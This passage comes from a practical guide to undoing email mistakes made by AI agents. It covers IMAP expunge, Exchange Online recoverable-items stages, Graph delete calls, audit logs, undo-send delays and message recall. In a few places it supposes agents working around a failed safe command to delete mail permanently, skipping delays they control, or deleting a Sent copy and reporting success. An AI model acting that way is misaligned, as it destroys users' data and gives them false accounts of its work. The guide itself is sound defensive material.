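Pimalaya's *himalaya 2.0.0*, the overview of the 2026 release, doesn't explain how deletion works in the current version and refers users to each command's built-in help. Version 2 changed the program substantially, so "message delete" may no longer move mail to the trash. The built-in help should describe what the installed version does, and a test on an unimportant message can confirm it.

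Version 2 of Himalaya can also send raw IMAP commands, so an agent can send EXPUNGE directly even if the delete command is safe. Version 2 can also connect through Gmail's or Microsoft's API instead of IMAP. By default, its general commands use the first connection configured for the account, so the user needs to check which connection was used before working out what the deletion did.

The agent's instructions may be out of date as well. Nous Research's instructions use version 1 configuration, but the installation command in them downloads Pimalaya's latest release. An agent following them could install version 2 and then run commands that no longer work as described. A failed command does no damage by itself, but the agent may then look for another way to delete the messages.

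#### When the trash folder has the wrong name

Himalaya needs the name of the trash folder, which in Gmail is "[Gmail]/Trash". Pimalaya's *himalaya 1.2.0* and the version 2 overview both show the user entering it by hand, under different setting names. Nous Research warns that version 1.2.0 silently ignores an older syntax for these settings and uses its default folder names instead. Himalaya would then look for a folder named "Trash", which a Gmail account normally doesn't have.

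If Gmail follows the IMAP standard here, the move fails and the message stays where it was. Under the standard, the server's error response can include a hint to create the missing folder and try again. A program that did so would create an ordinary Gmail label named "Trash". Messages moved there would leave the inbox, but Gmail wouldn't delete them after 30 days. The user could restore them at any time if they checked that label as well as the real trash.

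The greater danger is that an agent may conclude from the error that moving doesn't work, and switch to marking messages as deleted and expunging them. Nous Research describes a similar problem with sent mail. If the name of the sent folder is wrong, Himalaya sends the email but reports an error because it can't save a copy there. An agent that retries the command sends the recipient a duplicate. After any error, an agent should check what has already happened before it tries again.

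### A tool that deletes directly

*Delete message*, from the home automation program Home Assistant, describes an action that deletes an email by its UID, typically as part of an automation that runs when mail arrives. The documentation warns that deleted messages "cannot be recovered" and tells users to check their triggers and filters first. The action doesn't offer a choice between moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently.

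Users with several mail accounts also have to filter by account. A UID identifies a message only within its folder, so UID 812 in a work inbox and UID 812 in a private one refer to different messages. An automation that combines the right UID with the wrong account could delete an unrelated message.

Users should assume the warning is true when setting up an automation, but they should still look for the message after a mistake. If the action marked the message as deleted and then expunged it, as is usual, a Gmail account with default settings will have kept it in All Mail. Moving messages to the trash instead of deleting them gives the user time to notice a badly written filter.

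### What mail providers can restore after an expunge

Once the server has expunged a message, recovery depends on the provider's backups. Backup terms differ among Fastmail (*How to restore deleted data*), Qboxmail (*Backup and recovery*), Infomaniak (*restore a mail account recover deleted emails*), the University of Bonn (*Data Protection*) and GoDaddy (*Is my email backed up?*).

| Provider | Who can start the recovery | Time allowed | Main limitation |
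|---|---|---|---|
| Fastmail | The user | 7 days after deletion | Restored mail may go back to the trash |
| Qboxmail | The user | Backups stay available for 15 days | One backup a day, at midnight |
| Infomaniak | The user, in its webmail | Depends on its retention limits | Misses mail that arrived and was deleted between backups |
| University of Bonn (computer science) | The postmaster, at the user's request | None stated | The postmaster "might" be able to help |
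| GoDaddy | Nobody | None after permanent deletion | Cannot restore mail deleted through a mail program |

A daily backup may not help recover new mail. In Infomaniak's example, the backup runs at 5 a.m., a message arrives at 8 a.m. and someone deletes it at 9:30 a.m. A restoration at 10 a.m. can't bring it back because no backup included it. Qboxmail's midnight backups probably have the same gap. This matters for agents that process mail as it arrives, since the messages they delete by mistake won't have been backed up yet.

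Fastmail avoids this gap by delaying permanent deletion. *Changes to delete behaviour with conversations* (Gondwana, 2012) explains that Fastmail kept deleted messages on disk for at least a week, even if a program had expunged them over IMAP, partly so users could restore mail that had arrived and disappeared between backups. Fastmail's current help page still gives a period of one week, after which mail is "gone forever".

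A Fastmail user should first check the trash, where the "Undelete" button returns messages to their previous folder. If the messages are no longer there:

1. Open "Settings", then "Restore data".
2. Choose "Restore deleted drafts and messages".
3. Select messages, drafts or both, and choose how far back to look, from ten minutes to a week.
4. Start the restoration, then open the saved search "Restored messages" to find the results.

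The ten-minute option is useful soon after an agent's mistake because it leaves out most of what the user deleted on purpose. Restoration can take from a few minutes to many hours. Each attempt replaces the results in the saved search, so the user should deal with one batch before starting another. Fastmail restores only one version of a draft, the largest of the last five in the backup.

Providers can sometimes restore deleted mail that their public tools can't. In 2012, a new Fastmail interface led some users to delete whole conversations when they meant to delete one message. Gondwana writes that the company paused its weekly cleanup and searched its logs for web deletions that removed more than one message from a conversation within ten seconds. It then began returning those messages to their original folders, each with a keyword that made it easy to find. Fastmail's server software,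 Cyrus, has a tool named "unexpunge" for restoring deleted messages. An administrator of another Cyrus server may be able to use it too, if the server hasn't yet removed the files.

Fastmail's logs also showed whether a deletion was made on the web or over IMAP. A user asking any provider for help should therefore say when the agent ran, which folders were affected and which mail program it used. Bonn's postmaster asks for similar details, including what the user did and what they want back.

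None of these terms applies to Yahoo, iCloud or Proton, because the IMAP standard doesn't require a provider to keep expunged mail. Users of these services should check the provider's current recovery terms before connecting an agent, and contact support the same day if mail is lost. With Proton, programs must also go through Proton Bridge, which keeps a synchronised copy of the mail on the user's computer and provides IMAP access to it.

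A phone or laptop that hasn't synchronised since the deletion may still have the missing messages. The user should take the device offline before opening its mail program, then export the messages. A program can upload the exported copies with IMAP's APPEND command, which adds a message to a folder without emailing it to anyone. Each uploaded copy counts as a new message with a new UID.

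## Restoring mail in Outlook and Exchange Online

Exchange Online is Microsoft's mail service for organisations, and Outlook is the program and website where people read that mail. A deleted message can pass through three folders before it is permanently removed, but Outlook's folder list shows only the first, Deleted Items. The ordinary call that programs use to delete a message skips that folder, so a user who finds nothing there after an agent's mistake may give up on messages they could still restore themselves.

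### The stages of a deletion

Deleting a message in Outlook moves it to Deleted Items, and the user can drag it back. If the user deletes it from there or empties the folder, the message moves to Recoverable Items, a hidden part of the mailbox. Pressing Shift+Delete sends it there directly. The subfolders that matter most for recovery are Deletions, which the user can open with Outlook's Recover Deleted Items tool, and Purges, which Outlook never shows. The periods for both in the table come from Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*.

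| Stage | Who can see the message | Who can restore it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted Items | The user and the administrator | The user | No limit by default |
| Deletions | The user, through Recover Deleted Items, and the administrator | Either | 14 days by default, 30 at most |
| Purges | The administrator | The administrator | Until the same period ends, if single item recovery is on |
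| Removed | Nobody | Nobody, except from a copy kept elsewhere | Not applicable |

Deleted Items keeps messages indefinitely unless the organisation has set a policy to remove them, whereas Gmail's trash deletes them after 30 days. Office Watch reported Microsoft's change to indefinite retention as the default, and *Still no good solution for cleaning deleted items via the Graph API*, a post on michev.info, a blog for Microsoft 365 administrators, confirms that the folder has no default 30-day limit.

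Microsoft's documentation uses "permanently deleted" inconsistently. *Change how long permanently deleted items are kept* uses it for messages in Deletions, which the user can restore quickly. Other pages use it for messages in Purges, which the user can't restore. The terms soft deletion (a move to Deletions) and hard deletion (a move to Purges, or removal) are clearer, and they also appear in the audit log.

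The 14-day period appears to run once for each message, without restarting when the message changes folders. According to Microsoft's description of Recoverable Items, a message stays in Purges only until its retention period expires. If an agent soft-deletes a message on 1 March and someone purges it from Deletions on 10 March, the administrator should plan to restore it by 15 March, not 24 March. Microsoft's *Explain retention in Exchange Online* describes expired messages as moving to Purges, which might give an administrator some extra time, but nobody should rely on it.

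Mass deletion can shorten the 14-day recovery period. Recoverable Items has a warning quota of 20 GB, and once a mailbox reaches it, Exchange removes the oldest items there first, even if their 14 days aren't over. If an agent deletes 25 GB of mail, Exchange could therefore remove some of it from Recoverable Items within days. The administrator should act on the day of the mistake, ideally starting with a hold, which raises the warning quota to 90 GB.

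If a user presses Shift+Delete on a folder they created, or deletes it from Deleted Items, Exchange hard-deletes the folder itself, which can't be recovered even under a hold. The messages in it go to Deletions, so the user can get them back but may have to sort them again.

### Three ways for a program to remove a message

Programs access Exchange Online mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's API for its online services. An agent can remove a message from the inbox with any of three Graph calls, each of which sends it to a different stage.

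| Call | Where the message goes | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| move, with Deleted Items as the destination | Deleted Items | The user moves it back |
| DELETE | Deletions | The user restores it with Recover Deleted Items |
| permanentDelete | Purges | An administrator restores it |

Microsoft's reference for DELETE doesn't name the destination folder. Practical 365's *Use the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK to Find and Remove Mailbox Items* gives the clearest account. The delete command in its script, which corresponds to DELETE, moves each message to Deletions, not Deleted Items. The article recommends using the move command to put messages in Deleted Items. In *Microsoft graph mail delete action(soft delete or hard delete)*, Nagarjuna11 (2026), a user of Google's security software, asked whether the software's Graph-based delete action was permanent. A Google employee replied that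 it appeared to be a soft deletion.

The difference between Deleted Items and Deletions has already misled people. In a SolarWinds forum thread, *We’re seeing and issue with Microsoft 365 email accounts*, a customer described a help-desk product's switch from Microsoft's older mail interface to Graph. Before the switch, processed emails went to Deleted Items. Afterward, they seemed to have been "removed completely from the mailbox". The product had probably started to use DELETE, in which case the messages were in Deletions and the customer had two weeks to retrieve them.

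Microsoft (2025) made the newer permanentDelete call generally available on 1 April 2025 for messages, mail folders, contacts, calendars and events, as part of replacing its older interface, Exchange Web Services. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* tested the call on one message. Graph did not prompt for confirmation or indicate whether the deletion had succeeded, but a low-level mailbox tool then showed the message in Purges.

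The Graph calls for soft-deleting and hard-deleting a message both run under Mail.ReadWrite, the permission to read and change mail, so a user can't let an agent do one without the other. The agent's log therefore has to show the full name of the call. The only visible differences in a hard-delete request may be the word "permanentDelete" at the end of the address and the request type, which is POST instead of DELETE.

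With the same permission, a program can permanently delete a whole mail folder and its items in one call. Microsoft's description of the call doesn't specify where the messages go, so anyone looking for them should check both Deletions and Purges.

The move call is the best choice for an agent that tidies mail, provided that it moves messages to the right folder. A program can also move messages into the hidden folders, and michev.info describes a move to Purges as a substitute for hard deletion, so a log entry that reads "move" is harmless only if the destination is. Microsoft's *message*, the reference page for the move call, states that Graph returns the moved message in its response. An agent that saves this response and the name of the original folder has what it needs to put the message back.

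### How long a message stays in Purges

Sources differ on when Exchange removes a message deleted with permanentDelete. According to Microsoft's *Remove-MgBetaUserMessagePermanent*, Exchange removes messages without a hold "after a set period of time". But according to Office 365 for IT Pros, the Managed Folder Assistant, which cleans up mailboxes, removes them the next time it processes the mailbox. An administrator may have weeks to restore a message if the first account is right, but hardly any time if the second is.

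How long a message stays in Purges depends on a mailbox setting called single item recovery. When it is on, the Managed Folder Assistant leaves the message there until the mailbox's retention period for deleted items expires. The administrator therefore has 14 days to recover it by default, or up to 30 if the organisation has raised the limit. When the setting is off and the mailbox has no hold, nothing protects the message, and it is safer to rely on the description in Office 365 for IT Pros.

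Microsoft's documentation supports the longer period for most mailboxes, since Exchange Online turns on single item recovery when it creates a mailbox. Microsoft's *Recover deleted messages in a user's mailbox in Exchange Online* adds that the setting must be on before the message is deleted. An administrator can check a mailbox with the Get-Mailbox command, which shows the setting as SingleItemRecoveryEnabled and the number of days as RetainDeletedItemsFor.

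This conclusion is based on Microsoft's general rules for the Purges folder. Office 365 for IT Pros found the message there in its test but didn't report how long it stayed. The following dates assume that single item recovery is on, the mailbox has no hold, and Recoverable Items stays below its warning quota.

| What the agent did on 1 March | User can restore until | Administrator can restore until |
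|---|---|---|
| Moved the message to Deleted Items | No deadline while it stays there | No deadline while it stays there |
| DELETE, with the default 14 days | 15 March | 15 March |
| DELETE, with the maximum 30 days | 31 March | 31 March |
| permanentDelete, with the default 14 days | Not at all | 15 March |
| permanentDelete, with the maximum 30 days | Not at all | 31 March |

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, permanentDelete is R3 in an organisation's mailbox, while DELETE is closer to R1 if the user knows where to look.

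An administrator can raise the limit to 30 days for one mailbox or all of them, but only in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line environment. The command for a single user is Set-Mailbox with -RetainDeletedItemsFor 30. The change takes about three minutes and is a sensible precaution before anyone connects an agent. It applies only to existing mailboxes, so the organisation has to change a separate mailbox plan to cover any it creates later.

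### What a hold preserves

A Litigation Hold preserves everything in a mailbox, while an In-Place Hold preserves only items that match a search. Either one stops the Managed Folder Assistant from clearing Deletions and Purges. Retention policies, and the eDiscovery holds that organisations use to collect evidence for legal cases, can also preserve hard-deleted messages, but in a separate subfolder named DiscoveryHolds. An administrator who finds Purges empty may still find the mail there.

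While a hold is in force, Exchange also keeps earlier versions of messages. If a person or an agent changes a message's subject, body, attachments, sender, recipients or dates, Exchange first saves the original in a subfolder named Versions. It doesn't do this for drafts, so if an agent overwrites a draft, the earlier text is lost even under a hold. A message's folder is also not among the properties that trigger a copy, so a hold won't show where messages were before an agent archived them.

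A hold placed after the mistake can save messages that are still in Deletions or Purges, but it can't bring back anything Exchange has already removed. The restoration should be complete before the administrator lifts the hold, because automatic clean-up then resumes and Exchange removes the copies in Versions.

michev.info's *Can you delete mailbox items on hold via the Graph API?* tested whether a program could get around a hold. The author used Graph to find the Purges folder, picked a message there and sent a DELETE request for it. Graph refused with the error "403 Forbidden". The test covered one message and the ordinary DELETE call, not permanentDelete, but its result matches Microsoft's rule that users can't purge items under a hold. The author had reason to check, since a bug in Outlook's web version had let users bypass holds about seven years earlier.

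The same test showed that a program can list the contents of Purges through Graph, even though Outlook can't. A script with access to the mailbox might therefore be able to read a hard-deleted message and save its text while the user waits for an administrator. The test didn't include moving a message out of the folder.

### Recovery by the user

The user should first look in Deleted Items and move anything they need back to its folder. If the messages aren't there:

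1. Open Deleted Items in Outlook and start Recover Deleted Items.
2. Find the missing messages, if possible by the date on which the agent ran.
3. Select them and restore them.
4. Check the inbox and other folders for the restored messages before closing the agent's case.

The same tool can also purge messages, so the user should check which button they are clicking. If single item recovery is on, a message purged by mistake moves to the Purges folder, and an administrator can restore it until the retention period ends.

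Restoring thousands of messages by hand is slow, but a script may be able to do it. Practical 365 notes that Graph has a fixed name for the Deletions folder, RecoverableItemsDeletions, which works in any mailbox language. The Google employee in Nagarjuna11's thread suggested that moving a message from there to another folder might restore it. That was a guess, so anyone who tries it should start with one unimportant message. The script also needs the agent's log to tell the agent's deletions from the user's.

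### Recovery by an administrator

To restore a few messages, the administrator can use the Exchange admin center, the website for managing the organisation's mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted data in Exchange Online*, the administrator opens "Recipients" and then "Mailboxes", selects the user, and chooses "Recover deleted items" under "More actions".

PowerShell suits larger repairs and gives the administrator control over which hidden folder to search:

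1. Place a hold on the mailbox. Litigation Hold and In-Place Hold require an Exchange Online Plan 2 licence. Without one, raise the retention period to 30 days, which probably also extends the time for messages that are already in Recoverable Items.
2. Run Get-MailboxFolderStatistics with -FolderScope RecoverableItems to see how many items each hidden folder contains.
3. Run Get-RecoverableItems to list the messages in Deletions, narrowing the search by subject and date range.
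4. Run it again with -SourceFolder PurgedItems to list the messages in Purges.
5. When the list is right, run Restore-RecoverableItems with the same folder and filters.

Office 365 for IT Pros says that administrators can't use Get-RecoverableItems to retrieve messages removed with permanentDelete, but michev.info's *Microsoft updates the \*-RecoverableItems cmdlets to include results from the Purges folder* shows the command listing an item from Purges and the matching restore command recovering it. Microsoft also says that an update extended both commands to Purges in the versions of Exchange that organisations run on their own servers. The administrator should try the commands and name the Purges folder explicitly, because a search of Deletions alone would miss these messages.

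If the commands find nothing, Microsoft's eDiscovery tools can search the hidden folders and recover items from them, including messages in DiscoveryHolds. Some users also have an archive mailbox, a second mailbox for older mail. By default, Exchange moves items from the main mailbox's Recoverable Items to the archive's after 14 days, according to Microsoft's *Increase the Recoverable Items quota for mailboxes on hold*. The administrator should search the archive too before telling the user a message is lost.

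### What the audit log records

Exchange Online keeps an audit log of what people and programs do in each mailbox, which provides an independent check on the agent's own log. Four types of entry are relevant to missing mail. The definitions and defaults in the table come from Microsoft's guide to mailbox auditing.

| Entry | What happened | Logged by default | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
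| Move | The message went to another folder | No | The user's other folders, including the archive |
| MoveToDeletedItems | The message went to Deleted Items | Yes | Deleted Items |
| SoftDelete | The message went to Recoverable Items | Yes | Deletions |
| HardDelete | The message left the user's reach | Yes | Purges, then DiscoveryHolds |

Another Microsoft guide to tracing deleted mail describes SoftDelete as a move to Deleted Items, but the table's definition better fits Microsoft's account of Recoverable Items. An administrator who sees SoftDelete should therefore look first in the Deletions folder.

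The log also records deletions made by programs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Mailbox Import-Export Graph APIs Leave No Audit Trail* (2025) describes a test that removed several mailbox items with the permanent deletion calls and then searched the log for hard deletions. The search found an entry for each type of item. An administrator can run this kind of search with the Search-UnifiedAuditLog command, giving the user's address, the dates of the agent's run and the operations SoftDelete, HardDelete and MoveToDeletedItems.

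Exchange doesn't log Move actions by default, so an agent can move thousands of messages from the inbox to other folders without leaving any Move entries. The administrator can add Move to the logged actions with Set-Mailbox, but this only records later moves. Microsoft then stops automatically updating the list of logged actions for that type of user, so the administrator has to add new ones by hand. The extra work is probably worthwhile for an agent that will file or archive mail.

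By default, Exchange keeps audit entries for 90 days, much longer than it keeps most deleted messages. An administrator may still be able to establish in May that an agent hard-deleted a message in March, even though the message itself is gone. A missing entry doesn't prove that nothing was deleted, because Exchange can't save more entries in Recoverable Items once that folder reaches its quota, normally 30 GB. An agent that deletes mail on a large scale can fill the quota.

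The log also records changes to inbox rules by default, under the name UpdateInboxRules. Inbox rules, like Gmail filters, keep working after the agent that created them stops, so the administrator should search for these entries at the same time. The user should remove any unwanted rule before restoring mail.

### Backups outside Exchange

Once Exchange has removed a message from Purges, it can be restored only from a copy held elsewhere. CodeTwo's *How to recover user emails in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a company that sells backup software, says Microsoft's own tools cannot recover such mail. A paid backup may also copy mail only once a day, as the mail providers' backups do.

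An organisation with its own developers can also write a program that saves complete copies of messages before an agent starts work and loads them back afterwards. The program would use the Graph calls for importing and exporting mailbox data, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available in May 2026. Exports need supervision because they copy private mail. In June 2025, while the calls were still in preview, Office 365 for IT Pros reported that they left no entries in the audit log, a gap that Microsoft acknowledged.

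### Personal Outlook.com accounts

Outlook.com is Microsoft's mail service for private users. An agent with the Mail.ReadWrite permission can use both DELETE and permanentDelete on these personal accounts too, but the user has no administrator to place a hold, search the Purges folder with PowerShell or read the audit log.

Mail that an agent removed from a private Outlook.com account with DELETE should still be recoverable. In *delete email by java code using Graph API* (2022), a question on Microsoft's Outlook.com forum, a user complained that messages deleted through Graph had gone to the recoverable items instead of Deleted Items. Exchange Online behaves the same way, so the private user should open Recover Deleted Items as soon as possible. Exchange Online keeps recoverable items for 14 days by default and 30 at most, but a private user shouldn't assume that Outlook.com follows the same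 limits.

A message removed with permanentDelete is effectively lost to a private user. As with IMAP, the best chance of recovery is a device that hasn't synchronised since the deletion, because it may still have a copy. Two other options are unlikely to work. The user can contact Microsoft support the same day, or someone with programming experience can try to read the Purges folder through Graph, which michev.info describes doing in an Exchange Online mailbox.

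## Stopping, recalling or correcting a sent email

A sender can cancel an email only while it is waiting to be sent. Once it has arrived, Exchange Online can delete it from colleagues' mailboxes and sometimes from those of partner organisations. For most outside recipients, the sender can only send a correction.

### Undo-send is a delay

With Undo Send, the mail program holds an email for a set number of seconds before sending it, and clicking Undo during that time cancels the sending. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* therefore says "delay send" is a better name, and Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac* says the feature is not true message recall.

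The length of the delay varies by program. The table draws on Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, the consumer organisation Which?, and Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* and 2026 release notes for new Outlook.

| Where the user clicks Send | Available delay |
|---|---|
| Gmail in a browser | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds |
| New Outlook for Windows | Up to 30 seconds since January 2026, previously 10 |
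| New Outlook for Mac | Up to 120 seconds |
| Outlook.com in a browser | 5 or 10 seconds, possibly longer now |
| Outlook's mobile app | None |

Gmail's default is 5 seconds, according to Ask Leo!, so anyone whose agent works in the browser should raise it to 30.

### Mail sent by a program

Most agents send mail through the Gmail API, Microsoft Graph or SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which mail programs use to pass outgoing messages to a server) instead of clicking a Send button. The evidence suggests that the undo-send delay doesn't apply to mail sent in these ways, but this is not settled.

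Google's API reference describes the send call as sending the message to its recipients and doesn't mention a delay. Microsoft describes what usually happens after a program sends mail through Graph:

1. Outlook saves the message in Drafts, and Graph returns the response "202 Accepted".
2. Exchange's transport service, which handles delivery, makes its own copy of the message.
3. Exchange moves the original from Drafts to Sent Items.
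4. The transport service applies the organisation's policies and passes the message on for delivery.

None of these steps waits for the user to click Undo. For SMTP, the best evidence is *Gmail's Undo Send Not Working*, a guide by the email software company Inbox Zero. The guide says that mail sent from Apple Mail, Outlook or Thunderbird bypasses Gmail's undo feature.

A user can test this by setting Gmail's delay to 30 seconds, having the agent send a message to a second account and noting when it arrives. Even if the message arrives late, the delay is useful only if the user can cancel the message. Until a test shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that an agent's mail leaves immediately.

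A "202 Accepted" response in an agent's log means only that Exchange has accepted the request, according to Microsoft, so the message may not have reached anyone. If delivery fails, a non-delivery report normally arrives in the sender's inbox. Checking there first can keep the user from sending corrections to people who never received the original.

### How much a delay saves

Suppose an agent sends one message a second, each message is held for a fixed delay before it leaves, and the user stops the agent after 60 seconds. The number of messages that have already left is the sending rate multiplied by the difference between the user's reaction time (here, 60 seconds) and the delay, or zero if the delay is longer.

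| Delay | Messages gone | Messages the user can still cancel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| 120 seconds | 0 | 60 |

The last column assumes that the user can cancel all the waiting messages at once. With the 30-second delay, one message goes out every second while the user cancels the remaining 30 one by one. If each cancellation takes two seconds, about half of them still go out.

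Sixty seconds may also be optimistic. Summer Yue's messages to her agent spanned three minutes. At this rate, an agent could have sent 180 emails in that time, and a 30-second delay would have let her stop only the last 30. An agent that sends mail unsupervised needs a delay of several minutes, longer than any of the undo-send settings above.

### Ways to create a longer delay

#### Drafts that a person sends

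The safest arrangement is for the agent to write drafts and a person to send them. Microsoft Graph's permissions can enforce this. *Mail.ReadWrite*, a guide to the permission of the same name, says that the permission lets a program create and change mail but not send it. Without a separate permission, Mail.Send, the agent can't send ordinary email through Graph, although it may still trigger invitation emails if it has access to the calendar.

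Gmail's permissions are less helpful here because gmail.modify and gmail.compose both allow sending. The software that connects the agent to the account therefore has to impose the restriction, for example by providing a tool with no send command.

Checking and sending 100 drafts at 30 seconds each takes the user 50 minutes, and someone who has to approve that many may stop reading them carefully.

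#### Deferred sending through Graph

A program can have Exchange hold a message until a set time. Graph's mail calls have no ordinary setting for this, but a program can add a hidden Outlook property that contains the sending time. *Send a delayed message*, a script from PnP, a community of Microsoft 365 developers, does this and requests only the Mail.Send permission.

According to Microsoft's *PidTagDeferredSendTime Canonical Property*, a message leaves immediately if its deferred sending time has already passed in UTC, the international time standard. A program in New York that adds ten minutes to its local time and labels the result as UTC would therefore send every message immediately.

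PnP's script doesn't show how to cancel a message. In an ordinary Graph send, the message stays in Drafts until the transport service has copied it. A deferred message probably waits there too, so deleting it should cancel the send. It is safer to test this with an unimportant message first. The sendMail call doesn't return the message's ID, so it is better for the program to create a draft, save its ID in case the message has to be deleted, and send the draft with a second call.

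Deferred sending also delays urgent replies. The developer should add the delay in ordinary code, outside the language model's control, because an agent that sets the delay itself can skip it.

#### A rule that holds outgoing mail

Classic Outlook has a rule that can delay all outgoing mail, but new Outlook for Windows doesn't, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. Such a rule probably wouldn't affect mail sent through Graph anyway, since that mail doesn't pass through the user's Outlook program.

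A rule on the mail server can stop a message before it is delivered, even if the agent ignores its instructions. Exchange applies the administrator's policies to mail sent through Microsoft Graph, and a policy can reject a message because of its content. An administrator can also have Exchange hold messages until a moderator approves them, but the moderator then has to read the user's mail. The rule should cover only the agent's account, or only its mail to outside recipients, to avoid delaying everyone's mail.

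#### A queue in the agent's software

A queue gives the user the most control. The agent's send command adds each message to the queue, and a separate program sends the message after, say, ten minutes. The user can clear the queue with one command, and the program can pause automatically if the agent adds an unusual number of messages.

Someone has to build and maintain the queue, and the queue offers no protection if the agent also has a password or access token that lets it send mail directly. If the queue runs on the user's computer, disconnecting the network stops both the agent and outgoing mail. The waiting messages may be sent as soon as the computer reconnects, so the user should clear the queue before reconnecting.

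### Recall in Exchange Online

Outlook's recall feature tries to delete a message that has already arrived in a colleague's mailbox:

1. Open the message from Sent Items.
2. Choose the recall option. In classic Outlook, it is under "File", "Info" and then "Resend or Recall".
3. If Outlook offers the choice, select whether to delete the message or replace it with a new one.
4. Open the link in the recall report, which normally arrives within a few minutes, and check the result for each recipient.

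Outlook sends a recall request to every recipient. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that Exchange intercepts the request, tries to hard-delete the original message and then discards the request. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, Exchange keeps trying for up to 24 hours. The deletion happens on the server, so it doesn't matter which mail program the recipient uses.

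By default, Exchange can recall messages that the recipient has already read, and it can find them in any folder except Drafts and Sent Items. The default age limit is 365 days, and Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) says that administrators can set it anywhere from 5 minutes to 10 years.

Recall doesn't remove copies that a colleague has forwarded by hand or with an inbox rule. It also doesn't work for public folders or for mailboxes on the organisation's own servers. If a recipient's mailbox is under a hold, eDiscovery searches can still find the recalled message.

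Recipients get no notice of a recall unless an administrator has turned notices on. A colleague who read the message before it disappeared may still act on it, so the sender should also send a correction.

#### How often recall works

Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives a success rate of over 90% for the current system and 40% for the older one, which depended on the recipient's copy of Outlook. The post also gives a figure of about 50% for the older system, but 40% fits better with its claim that the new system is more than twice as effective. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) also reports 40%, citing a 2019 Microsoft presentation. At that time, users attempted 800,000 recalls a day, so about 480,000 failed.

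Microsoft based its comparison on several months of use by its own employees, so other organisations may get different results. The rate also counts deletions, and a recipient may have read a message before Exchange deleted it.

If 40 of the 60 messages in the earlier example went to colleagues, recall with a 90% success rate would remove 36 of them, leaving 4 plus the 20 sent outside the organisation. The user would also have to start a separate recall for each message.

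#### Messages with no copy in Sent Items

A program can send mail through Graph without saving a copy in Sent Items, which leaves the user no message from which to start a recall. An administrator can still use Exchange's message trace to find out what the agent sent. The Get-MessageTraceV2 command lists the time, recipient and subject of each message from a given sender.

Administrators can use the same trace to check recalls, but it shows the recall request as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because Exchange discards the request either way. The trace details show the correct result.

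### Recall across organisations

Until 2026, recall worked only within one organisation. Exchange can't delete mail from a mailbox on another company's service. Microsoft cited privacy and legal reasons for excluding all outside recipients, even those who used Exchange Online.

Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that an organisation using Exchange Online can now let chosen outside organisations recall messages they have sent to its users. The feature is off by default, and a recall fails unless the recipient's administrator has turned it on and added the sender's organisation to a list. Microsoft planned to complete the rollout by early September 2026, and its public roadmap listed the feature as "Rolling out" (Microsoft, 2026).

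The sender's administrator can't turn this on for another organisation's mailboxes, so an organisation that plans to let an agent email a regular partner should first ask the partner to add it to the list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) notes that nothing comparable exists for messages sent to Gmail or Proton addresses.

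Once Gmail's Undo Send period is over, it is "not otherwise possible to recall an email", according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

### Removal by an administrator

An administrator can remove a message from colleagues' mailboxes without using recall. In Google Workspace, the administrator can authorise a service account (an account for a program) to act on behalf of users. The program can then find the message in each mailbox and move it to the trash. With Microsoft Graph, an administrator can grant a program the Mail.ReadWrite permission for every mailbox in the organisation or only for particular ones.

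Both companies also have ready-made tools for this, including Google's security investigation tool and Microsoft's eDiscovery and Defender products. The organisation's licence determines which ones an administrator can use.

The program should search by Message-ID, because a search by subject may also find replies and unrelated mail. It should trash the messages in Gmail or use the ordinary DELETE call in Graph, so that colleagues can restore anything it removes by mistake. Permission to search and change everyone's mail is a risk, so the administrator should revoke it when the work is done and never give it to the agent that made the mistake.

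### Correcting a message to an outside recipient

An answer on Microsoft Learn recommends sending a follow-up email to recipients outside the organisation. The follow-up should identify the earlier message by its subject and time, give the correct information and state what the recipient should do. If the mistake involves a payment or an appointment within hours, a phone call is safer.

If the message was confidential, the sender should ask the recipient to delete it, along with any attachments and forwarded copies, and to confirm having done so. The recipient may refuse, and the sender can't check whether the message was deleted. The correction shouldn't repeat the confidential text. If it goes to several people, the sender should put their addresses in the Bcc field so that they can't see one another's addresses.

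The sender may still control some of what the message disclosed. If the email linked to a shared document, the document's owner can remove access, although someone may already have downloaded a copy. If the email contained a password, the user should change it before writing the correction.

An organisation may also have legal duties if the message disclosed personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organisation doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it generally also has to tell the people whose data was disclosed.

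An email sent to the wrong client can be such a breach, whether a person or an agent sent it. The user should tell the person responsible for data protection the same day, without waiting to see whether a recall works. A successful recall or a recipient's confirmation may affect how serious the risk is, so the organisation should keep a record of both. Other countries have different rules and deadlines.

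### Why the Sent copy should stay

Deleting an email from the Sent folder does not delete the recipient's copy. Canary Mail's *Can You Unsend an Email?* says that in Gmail doing so removes only the sender's copy. In Exchange Online, the transport service has already made its own copy by the time the message appears in Sent Items.

Deleting the Sent copy of an email removes useful evidence. The copy shows the exact text, attachments, recipients and time, which the user needs to write an accurate correction or work out whose data the agent disclosed. In Outlook, the user also starts a recall from this copy. An agent told to "undo" an email may delete it and report success. If that happens, the user should restore it before trying a recall or writing to anyone.

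## Reversing calendar changes and invitations

When a meeting has guests, the organiser and each attendee have their own copy of the calendar entry. When somebody changes one copy, the calendar services pass the change to the others, often by email. Because these copies are separate, an organiser can restore a deleted meeting on their own calendar while the attendees' calendars still show it as cancelled.

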